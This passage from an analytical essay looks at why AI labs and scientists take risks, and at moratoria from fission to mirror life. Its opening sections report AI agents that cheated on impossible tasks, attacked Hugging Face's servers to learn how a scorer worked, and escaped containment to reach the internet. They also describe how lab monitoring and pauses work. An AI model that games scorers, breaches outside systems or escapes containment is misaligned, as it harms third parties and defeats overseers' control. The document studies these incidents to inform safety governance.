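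OpenAI let three outsiders investigate at its offices for six days: two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to cheat and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked.

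Wijk and colleagues set out to explain what the agents did, not why the staff launched the evaluation when they did. Their main findings don't link the attack to any employee's curiosity or wish for credit. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, after the message board had been active for more than a day, and many of the new agents joined it. This counts against such a link, because the staff presumably hadn't noticed what was happening and so can't have let it continue to see how it would end.

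The evidence that the safeguards were weak is much better. In August, OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. It had concentrated on its staff's own use of frontier models and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the most dangerous work. OpenAI seems to have underestimated the chance of a breach, p in the earlier calculation, for evaluations like the one in July.

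Other labs made similar mistakes. Anthropic accidentally gave some models internet access during tests, and the models gained unauthorised access to other systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Meta disclosed that a model reached a real organisation during an evaluation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

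Time pressure may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that it did. A hurried team is more likely to assign impossible tasks by accident, but a careless team with plenty of time can do the same. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers study such incidents for weeks or months, asking which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. They could also ask who approved the launch, which checks the team considered and left out, and whether anybody wanted to wait.

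### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each kind of work separately before deciding whether it could resume. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

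Individual researchers could do little about these decisions, because OpenAI stopped whole categories of work at once. It also chose to restart safety research first. The company acknowledged that the new security measures had caused great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that monitoring a run increases the computing power it needs by roughly 20%.

OpenAI also changed the rules for stopping a run. It now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security barrier, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects them to pause the run unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

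This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas before a launch it often falls on whoever wants a delay. But the research team still helps decide whether an alarm is false, and its members may badly want the run to finish. Leaving that decision to the safety and security teams would remove this influence. The agents could also keep working for up to an hour after the system first detects a problem.

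The August changes did not prevent another failure. On 20 September a research model escaped from a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. The shutdown mechanism also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack its own barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found new routes to the internet and ways for agents on separate tasks to communicate. Engineers curious about how agents might escape now have an approved way to investigate.

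OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, staff use and public release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, which makes pausing quicker, but someone still has to decide to give the order.

OpenAI has also begun to ask for written arguments that a run is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration,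 because developers find it hard to predict what a more capable model will do and can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Writing a safety case can correct a team's estimate of the risk, because the team has to produce evidence for it, but the team will still want the result just as much. If the researchers who want to run the experiment also write the safety case, they may choose the most reassuring evidence. At least one person who doesn't care about the result should therefore read the safety case and have the power to block the experiment.

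Outside evaluators could be such readers. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that will work inside the company. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

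These evaluators win recognition by finding faults, so their pursuit of credit should make the labs safer. But they depend on the labs for access, which could make them reluctant to offend. They mainly inspect and publish rather than approve launches, so they may discover that a run was reckless only after it has finished.

### When any one lab can go ahead

A cautious lab can cancel an experiment, but another lab may still run it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. In their model, all the members want what is best for everyone, but each makes an independent and imperfect estimate of the step's value. Even if most members realise that the step is harmful, one who overestimates its value can still take it, so the most optimistic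 member decides for the whole group. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

One of their examples is Joseph Rotblat, who later left Los Alamos. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms could start an explosive chain reaction. He decided to tell nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, which helped start the British project.

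Suppose ten teams at different labs are each considering an experiment that all of them would reject if they knew how dangerous it was. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If ten teams independently consider a dangerous experiment and each makes the right decision 19 times out of 20, at least one team will still run it about two times out of five. A single lab that considers ten such experiments in a year, with the same error rate, has the same chance of running at least one.

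Bostrom and colleagues give a more general formula. Let V be the true value of the step, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each of N teams estimates this value with a random error and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. The chance that at least one team wrongly goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the chance that a team's error is below x. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, each team has a chance of about 16% of making the mistake. With four teams, the chance that at least one makes it is already about 50%.

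In this model, nobody is selfish and errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, so curiosity and the pursuit of credit would make matters worse. If wanting the answer raised each team's chance of going ahead from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one of the ten teams went ahead would rise from 40% to 65%. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that the curse is more dangerous in science today than before the Enlightenment, because scientists now admire independent thinking and award honours and prizes for coming first.

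The 40% figure assumes that the teams make their mistakes independently. But AI labs use similar tests, read the same papers and hire each other's staff. If all ten teams relied on one misleading test, they would either all go ahead or all hold back, and the chance that the experiment took place would be only 5%. The true figure for ten otherwise similar teams is probably in between.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. Teams can share and discuss their evidence, although labs that keep their results secret can do this only partly, and people often disagree even when they have the same facts. A team can also allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic of the group, and go ahead only if the expected benefit is clearly above zero. In one version of the model, a team should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero when there are two teams,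 and at least one standard deviation above zero when there are four.

Or the teams can leave the decision to the group, even if some of them still disagree. They might follow an existing law or custom, or hold a vote. If ten teams voted and a majority had to approve, at least six would have to make the same mistake. If each team independently had a 5% chance of making it, the chance of six or more making it would be about three in a million. But if they all relied on the same misleading test, the chance would still be 5%, and the vote wouldn't help. A vote therefore helps most when the teams' errors are independent, which is also when the curse is worst.

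The result also depends on who votes. A vote among frontier labs would leave out people who decided not to build such models because they thought the danger was too great. Bostrom and colleagues note that this could make the vote more likely to approve the step, and that it may be fairer to include everyone the step would affect. Including them would increase s in the earlier calculation, the share of the damage that the people deciding take into account.

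Giving many people a veto makes it more likely that a worthwhile experiment will be blocked. If each of ten reviewers independently has a 5% chance of vetoing a worthwhile experiment, about 40% of worthwhile experiments will never happen. Some of those would have made AI safer. A lab could decide most experiments by majority vote and let a single reviewer veto only those that might do irreversible harm.

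Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who acted against the views of their peers have often done good. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of the people who could have done so apparently thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession as an objection to their argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The objection is stronger for an employee who warns the public about a dangerous experiment than for a team that wants to run one, because the team could cause irreversible damage.

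### Employees who want to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That so many employees asked for this suggests that researchers are not generally more reckless than their employers.

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because he didn't want to contribute to the race between Anthropic and OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence,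 although he believed the company was trying its best.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep developing AI responsibly at full speed for much longer. He published this on 6 September, the day after 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof.

Researchers can support a general slowdown and still be impatient to run their own experiments, because a general slowdown delays their rivals too. The letter is therefore good evidence that many employees are worried, but we can't infer from it how they would vote on an imminent launch. The signatories were also a minority of the industry's staff, and not all of them were researchers.

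An employee gives up more by resigning than by signing a letter, so resigning is stronger evidence of what she believes. But it also removes a cautious person from the lab. If the most worried people leave, the remaining staff will be more willing to take risks, even if nobody has changed their mind. An employee who stays can argue against a particular run if the lab lets her take part in the decision.

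### Competition as a simpler explanation

Competition between companies may be enough to explain the risks labs take, without curiosity or the pursuit of credit. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, and to keep its own safeguards "more protective" (quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). The company has also said that its pause in training hurt its competitive position and that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

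Governments have similar worries. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not, according to Axios.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking less care. The winner's level of safety, s, runs from 0, where disaster is certain, to 1, where there is no danger. The teams' "enmity", e, measures how much a team minds if a rival wins safely, from 0, where it doesn't mind at all, to 1, where it considers this as bad as a disaster.

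The case of two teams that know each other's abilities shows how the danger arises. Suppose one team is ahead by Δ, which means that it can be more careful than its rival by that amount and still win. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The rival then has a chance of nearly s − Δ of winning without a disaster. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth s × (1 − e) to it. It will therefore overtake when

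s − Δ > s × (1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader can prevent this only by keeping its safety level no higher than Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.25, it can raise its safety level to 0.8, which reduces the chance of disaster to 20%.

We can't use this model to determine whether money or credit causes the race, because either can make losing painful. As an illustration, suppose the teams cared only about credit and would get none after a disaster. If the runner-up got 21% less credit than the winner, as in structural biology, e would be 0.21, and a leader with the same lead of 0.2 would accept a 5% chance of disaster. If both teams believed the runner-up would get 59% less, as structural biologists told Hill and Stein they expected, the leader would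 accept a 66% chance. Companies that fear losing customers or investors could have an even larger e.

In the full model, extra teams, greater enmity and, more surprisingly, information about how far each team has got can all increase the danger. Rivals who know the race is close have a stronger reason to cut corners than rivals who are unsure. But telling researchers that coming second is less bad than they fear should reduce the danger, because it lowers enmity (e). A lab that wants to calm its staff should therefore be careful about how much it tells them about a rival's progress.

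Competition for customers is probably the simpler explanation when labs rush to train models they can sell. It may also explain some rushed evaluations, since a lab has to test a model before releasing it. It explains less about tests that no product depends on, and it doesn't fully explain the pauses. OpenAI stopped work on models it planned to sell, though it did so after a public failure that could have driven away customers and led to stricter regulation.

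An agreement that slowed every lab equally should remove most of the pressure to skip checks if competition is the only cause. If curiosity also matters, some teams would still want to start right away, much as physicists at Los Alamos kept working after Germany was no longer competing to build a bomb.

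## When scientists agreed to hold back

Scientists in other fields have sometimes agreed to give up publications or experiments they wanted, often before any law required it. The results have been mixed. Physicists failed to keep fission research secret in 1939 but succeeded a year later, and one biologist created gene-edited babies despite a norm against it that almost all his colleagues respected.

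### Fission, 1939 to 1946

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. When he learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject so that Germany couldn't use their results to build a bomb. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a bomb unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. In March he went along with the majority and asked *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay the group's papers.

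The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris to agree. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled writing to Joliot on 2 February to propose that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission himself and said nothing about secrecy, so the French had good reason to think he would publish first. In March they reported that splitting uranium releases neutrons, the particles that can split further atoms. No one had yet published the number of neutrons, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

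On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan to delay publication while protecting credit. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would wait to print them. Leading British physicists supported the idea. Joliot refused, and on 22 April his team published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, ending the first attempt at secrecy after about a month. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Germany wrote to their government about it.

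The French team later recalled several reasons for refusing. Joliot believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They also feared that rivals who published would eclipse them, and that they would then struggle to get money for research on nuclear power. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, gives only a procedural reason, that an American letter on the subject had already gone to *Physical Review*. The team's own account is more convincing about credit, because fear of being eclipsed is an unflattering motive to admit. The cable had offered to protect their priority, but the French found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to such an agreement, especially when the proposal seemed to come from two refugees without much standing.

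By the summer of 1940 Germany had defeated France, and American physicists were more willing to cooperate. Without any government involvement, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. He said he expected the papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own. Fermi had lost his temper at the idea of withholding his measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but Columbia persuaded him not to publish it. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon for their reactors, and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

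The discoverers of plutonium kept their credit despite waiting five years for publication. Glenn Seaborg, Edwin McMillan and two colleagues submitted the first paper to *Physical Review* in January 1941, and Seaborg and the same two colleagues submitted another in March. The journal printed both in April 1946, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. But nobody else had published the same discovery in the meantime, so the recorded submission dates were never needed to settle a dispute over priority.

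Szilard saw that junior physicists had more to lose by not publishing, so he suggested paying those who were not yet well known. Hill and Stein's finding that losing a race hurts novices most suggests he was right.

These physicists stopped publishing but kept experimenting, so they could still satisfy their curiosity. An AI lab that runs agents in weak containment endangers people during the experiment, whether or not it publishes the result. Breit's method would protect a lab's claim to credit if it delayed an announcement, but not if it delayed the experiment, because a journal can't record a date for a discovery the lab hasn't made yet.

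### Recombinant DNA

Biologists went further in 1974 and postponed experiments. They had just learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he put the experiment off after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria.

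This was a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a kind of research. No violations are known, although no one had the power to punish them. Because everyone was supposed to stop at once, biologists who complied didn't expect rivals to get ahead of them. The signatories included several of the people best placed to do the work, which made their request more believable than Szilard's.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The precautions were physical containment, which ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Lawyers at the meeting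 warned the scientists that they could be sued if somebody was hurt. In the earlier calculation, the threat of lawsuits would raise s, the share of the damage the scientists took into account.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. A scientist could partly make up for a less secure laboratory by using weaker bacteria, or the reverse. To copy random pieces of monkey DNA, for instance, she could use the strictest type of laboratory, or a less strict one with more thoroughly weakened bacteria. She could therefore still get her answer if she accepted the containment restrictions. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, as the risks came to look smaller than biologists had feared.

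NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants, and they are still "a term and condition of award" for institutions it supports (NIH, 2026). ORF Middle East also credits Asilomar with influencing the biosafety levels that laboratories use around the world. In August 2026, after nearly 50 years, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards in biomedical research at institutions it funds. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presents this as a way to strengthen oversight while removing red tape for low-risk work.

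The restraint became harder to maintain once there was a prize to win. Genentech, founded in 1976 to make drugs with the new technique, received no NIH grants, so it didn't have to follow the rules. In early 1977, a university team in San Francisco that was racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a carrier molecule NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work, and the public learned of it only months later, from a journalist. In 1978, a Harvard team took its attempt at the human gene to a high-containment laboratory in England. While the team was there, Genentech announced that it had made human insulin. The Harvard experiment failed for other reasons too, but the team had accepted a burden that some of its rivals had not.

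Critics complained that insiders had set a narrow agenda. The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the programme and concentrated on laboratory accidents, a problem biologists could solve with better laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel then let the work go ahead with extra precautions.

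Berg lost little by waiting. He shared the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, partly for his work on recombinant DNA. Nobody can say how much credit less famous scientists lost because of the moratorium, since they left no record of the experiments they gave up.

### Bird flu that spreads between mammals

In 2011 the virologists Ron Fouchier, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. An argument about the experiments began after they were finished. The researchers said their work would help health officials recognise dangerous mutations. Other scientists feared that an accident or a terrorist could start a pandemic.

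In December 2011 a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The following month 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. It lasted a year, and during that time the board approved revised versions of both papers, which were published in full, Kawaoka's in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June. Fouchier and Kawaoka gave up a year of further experiments and waited several months to publish, but they kept the credit for being first and became much better known than most virologists.

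The 2012 pause was voluntary, but the government imposed the next one. In October 2014, after several accidents at American government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for research that might make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It lifted the halt in December 2017 and required an extra review for such proposals. American officials later approved funding for Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams to resume.

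The rules are now stricter. In response to a May 2025 executive order, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced steps to end or suspend dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent more harmful properties. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal funding for this research. A project that might produce such an agent can receive funding only after an independent body has reviewed it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects paused until the review body existed and NIH had issued its own guidance, which was due by mid-November.

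Under the new policy, researchers first judge their own proposals and state in writing whether they are dangerous. A researcher who badly wants the result may underestimate the danger, so the policy adds reviewers who have less reason to want it. Each institution with such projects needs a committee of at least five experts with no conflict of interest, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless. If an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If the scientist doesn't, both the scientist and the institution can lose their federal funding for up to five years, which for most academic virologists would be worse than a rival publishing first.

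Some scientists think the policy goes too far. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad definitions would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear that vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will fund.

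The policy can't stop a company that takes no federal money. The government encourages such companies to adopt similar oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect their future eligibility for federal funds, but it acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such research. Frontier AI labs are similarly placed because they pay for their experiments mainly from investment and revenue.

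### Gene-edited babies

In 2015 a summit organised by the American, British and Chinese science academies concluded that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Chinese guidelines also prohibited creating them. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, ignored both, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born the following year.

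There is good evidence that He wanted to be first. His team wrote in a document for an ethics committee that it hoped to stand out in an increasingly competitive field, and predicted that its work would surpass in vitro fertilisation, which had earned a Nobel Prize. He hired a publicist, prepared videos and submitted a paper to *Nature*. He told the Associated Press that he felt a responsibility to set an example as well as to be first. The court that convicted him said he had sought fame and profit.

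He Jiankui said he wanted to help families affected by HIV, and he may have meant it. But only the fathers carried the virus, and clinics could already reliably prevent them from infecting their children by washing the sperm. The medical gain was therefore small and the risk to the children unknown, so fame explains his decision better than medical benefit does. The court's finding is weaker evidence than his own documents, because the Chinese authorities had reason to present the case as one man's ambition. He also owned biotechnology companies, so his motives of credit and money are as hard to separate as they are at AI labs.

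Disapproval didn't deter him, apparently because he expected other scientists to admire him once the children were born. Several American scientists knew or suspected what he was planning, and some advised him against it, but none made it public. He had raised his own money, so no funder could block the work.

His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 the court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China has since made it a crime to implant edited human embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years. No major journal published his paper, but everyone in the field knows that He Jiankui was first. In 2023, after his release, Wuchang University of Technology in Wuhan appointed him to head a genetic medicine institute. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced in 2019 that he wanted to do something similar but said he would wait for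 official approval.

In Stanford FSI's *Health Policy Forum*, the law professor Hank Greely says that scientific bodies' guidance on editing human genomes has largely held. No other births of gene-edited babies have been confirmed. Punishment may be part of the reason, but most scientists had followed the norm before anyone went to prison. Commercial interest is growing, however, and by late 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing. Company founders may care less than university scientists about publishing in *Nature*.

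### Mirror life

In the most recent case, some scientists gave up a goal they had chosen themselves, which was to create a mirror bacterium. Many molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems might fail to fight it, and the viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not attack it, so it could spread through people, animals and crops.

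On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to attempts to create mirror bacteria. They supported the call with a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. JCVI, the institute where one of the organisers works, says that creating mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal for several of the authors. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working on a mirror cell and stopped after studying the risks, Common Dreams reports. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some signatories describe themselves as passionate defenders of intellectual curiosity but say that mirror bacteria are an exception.

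These scientists changed their minds about p and H, the chance and size of the harm, and that was enough to outweigh their interest in the result. But in the magic-trick experiments, volunteers who knew the odds still gambled more often when they were curious. Two differences may explain why the scientists held back. A mirror bacterium could kill them and their families along with everyone else, so they had reason to count all of the damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* also cites scientists who think creating one is more than ten years away, and it is easier to give up an experiment that nobody can do yet.

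Support for the restraint grew during 2025 and 2026. The National Academies in the United States held a workshop on the risks and possible governance, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders. According to ECOticias, a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and two American philanthropic funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund attempts to create mirror organisms. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 added the first substantial penalty by classifying the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. Anyone who does it with federal money can lose that money.

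Funders used to be less cautious. The European Union, the United States and China all paid for mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019 (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*), although scientists had published a warning in 1992. Ireland knows of no group that is now trying to make a mirror organism, and the signatories said the same in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) note in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a working mirror cell. They expect that some scientists may still try because they doubt the danger or think they can control it.

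Scientists still disagree about which earlier steps to restrict. Mirror versions of single molecules can't reproduce, and may make good drugs because they last longer in the body. A UN scientific board considers their risks low, according to UNU. But chemists are learning to make larger parts of a mirror cell, while other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, and combining these skills could make a mirror bacterium possible. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises the 2024 appeal for not explaining which preparatory work should stop. *Mirror Life* (2025), a blog post on the debate, describes the Manchester and National Academies meetings as attempts to agree on such limits.

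A violation might also stay hidden until it was too late. Kalra and colleagues argue that there are few reliable early warnings, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports a possible way to detect mirror organisms. That would help to find organisms that already exist, but Kalra and colleagues' strategy depends on acting before any exist. They recommend open cooperation between countries, especially the United States and China, and want the United States to renounce mirror life even if it suspects that others are pursuing it.

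The agreement has lasted two years, but it has hardly been tested, because the experiment is still impossible. It will be harder to keep once a laboratory has most of the parts and its staff begin to wonder whether the parts would work.

### Which of these conditions AI labs meet

The table compares the five episodes on conditions that might make restraint easier.

| Episode | Number of actors | Visibility of violations | Control of funding | Commercial stakes | Credit of those who held back |
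|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | A few laboratories | High, because a violation was a published paper | Little used before the war | Some, from hopes of nuclear power | Protected by recorded dates |
| Recombinant DNA | Few at first, then many | Low until someone published or talked | Strong over universities, none over companies | Low in 1974, high by 1978 | Partly protected, because everyone paused together |
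| Bird flu | A few dozen specialists | Moderate, through grants and papers | Strong, mostly public | Low | Largely kept, after a delay |
| Gene-edited babies | Many clinics and laboratories | Low until the births | Weak, since He raised his own money | Moderate and growing | Not protected |
| Mirror life | Few, and none close | Low | Fairly strong, mostly public and charitable | Low for organisms, higher for molecules | Little to lose yet |

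Five famous cases aren't enough to show which condition matters most, and they leave out scientists who held back without telling anyone. Changes within a single episode are more informative. Joliot refused an offer that protected his priority, because he didn't trust the others to keep to it, but Breit's committee made a similar offer work by controlling what the journals printed. The DNA researchers held back while everybody had paused, but their restraint weakened when companies not bound by the rules began to compete with them.

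AI labs clearly meet only the first condition. A handful of companies train the most capable models, fewer than the groups that could work with recombinant DNA by the late 1970s. Their leaders know one another and could meet in one room. But even a small group can reach an agreement only if its members believe the others will keep to it, and the leading labs accuse each other of racing.

Outsiders can detect some violations at AI labs. A company would struggle to hide the data centres it needs for a very large training run, and staff who change employers take information with them. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a team spent three weeks testing its containment or one afternoon. Hugging Face found out about OpenAI's July evaluation because the agents attacked its servers. By then, a promise to test carefully would already have failed. The outside evaluators who now work inside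 some labs could make inadequate testing easier to detect.

No public funder can discipline frontier labs the way NIH disciplines universities. Losing federal grants for five years would ruin many virologists but would hardly affect a company funded by investment and sales. But managers inside each company control the computing power and can stop a researcher's experiment more quickly than any grant agency could. Labs are therefore well equipped to restrain their own staff but have few ways to restrain one another.

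Commercial stakes make it harder for AI labs to hold back than it was for any of the five groups. In 1974 Berg's colleagues gave up experiments that nobody yet knew how to sell. An AI lab that pauses may lose customers and investors, and the insulin race shows how quickly a scientific rivalry changes when a product seems achievable. Labs should find it easier to hold back from experiments that no product depends on, such as attempts to prove famous theorems or tests of models deliberately given bad traits. They might therefore start with an agreement about those.

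Labs also have no arrangement that protects the credit of a team that waits. They could copy Breit and record the date of a finished result while keeping it private, but a team that postpones a run has no result to record. That team can be sure of keeping its place in the race only if its rivals stop too, as the biologists did in 1974. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 covered only its own work, so its researchers had no such assurance. The employees who signed the July letter wanted an international effort to pace AI development, which could provide that assurance.

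The mirror-life scientists had another advantage that isn't in the table. They agreed about the danger, and it threatened them as much as anybody. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, and the more ordinary harm from escaped agents falls mostly on other people. A lab's staff could therefore worry about human extinction, as many do, and still not feel that they should give up next week's agent run.

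## Changing what earns credit, and imposing safety rules

Most of the scientists who held back in those five episodes had to give up something they wanted. Other remedies require less sacrifice. Journals can ensure that a team loses little credit by being careful, and universities or governments can forbid an experiment until somebody else has checked it.

### Protecting the team that comes second

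Many journals reject a scooped paper because it is no longer new. In January 2018 the editors of PLOS Biology announced in *The importance of being second* that they would consider such papers if they were submitted within six months of the rival paper's publication. They argued that a finding is more believable when two teams reach it independently, and that getting this confirmation is better than paying for a replication later. They hoped that beaten teams would use the six months to support their results fully. Under the current rule, described in PLOS's *Complementary Research*, a team is also protected if a rival's paper appears after the team submits its own. PLOS extended the six-month protection to all six of its journals that select papers for novelty.

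Nobody seems to have measured whether this has slowed any races, but Hill and Stein's figures suggest what such a rule could do. Scooped papers in structural biology received 21% fewer citations than the winners', apparently mostly because they appeared in less prestigious journals. Among papers in ranked journals, the gap was 4% once Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. If every journal treated both papers alike, the runner-up might keep about 96% of the credit instead of 79%. For the team in the earlier example, which saw a 50% chance of a rival, the risk of being beaten would then add less than 0.1% a month to what it loses by waiting, instead of about 0.5%. This would take more than one publisher, and biologists who expect to lose 59% of their citations if scooped would have to trust the protection before it changed how they worked.

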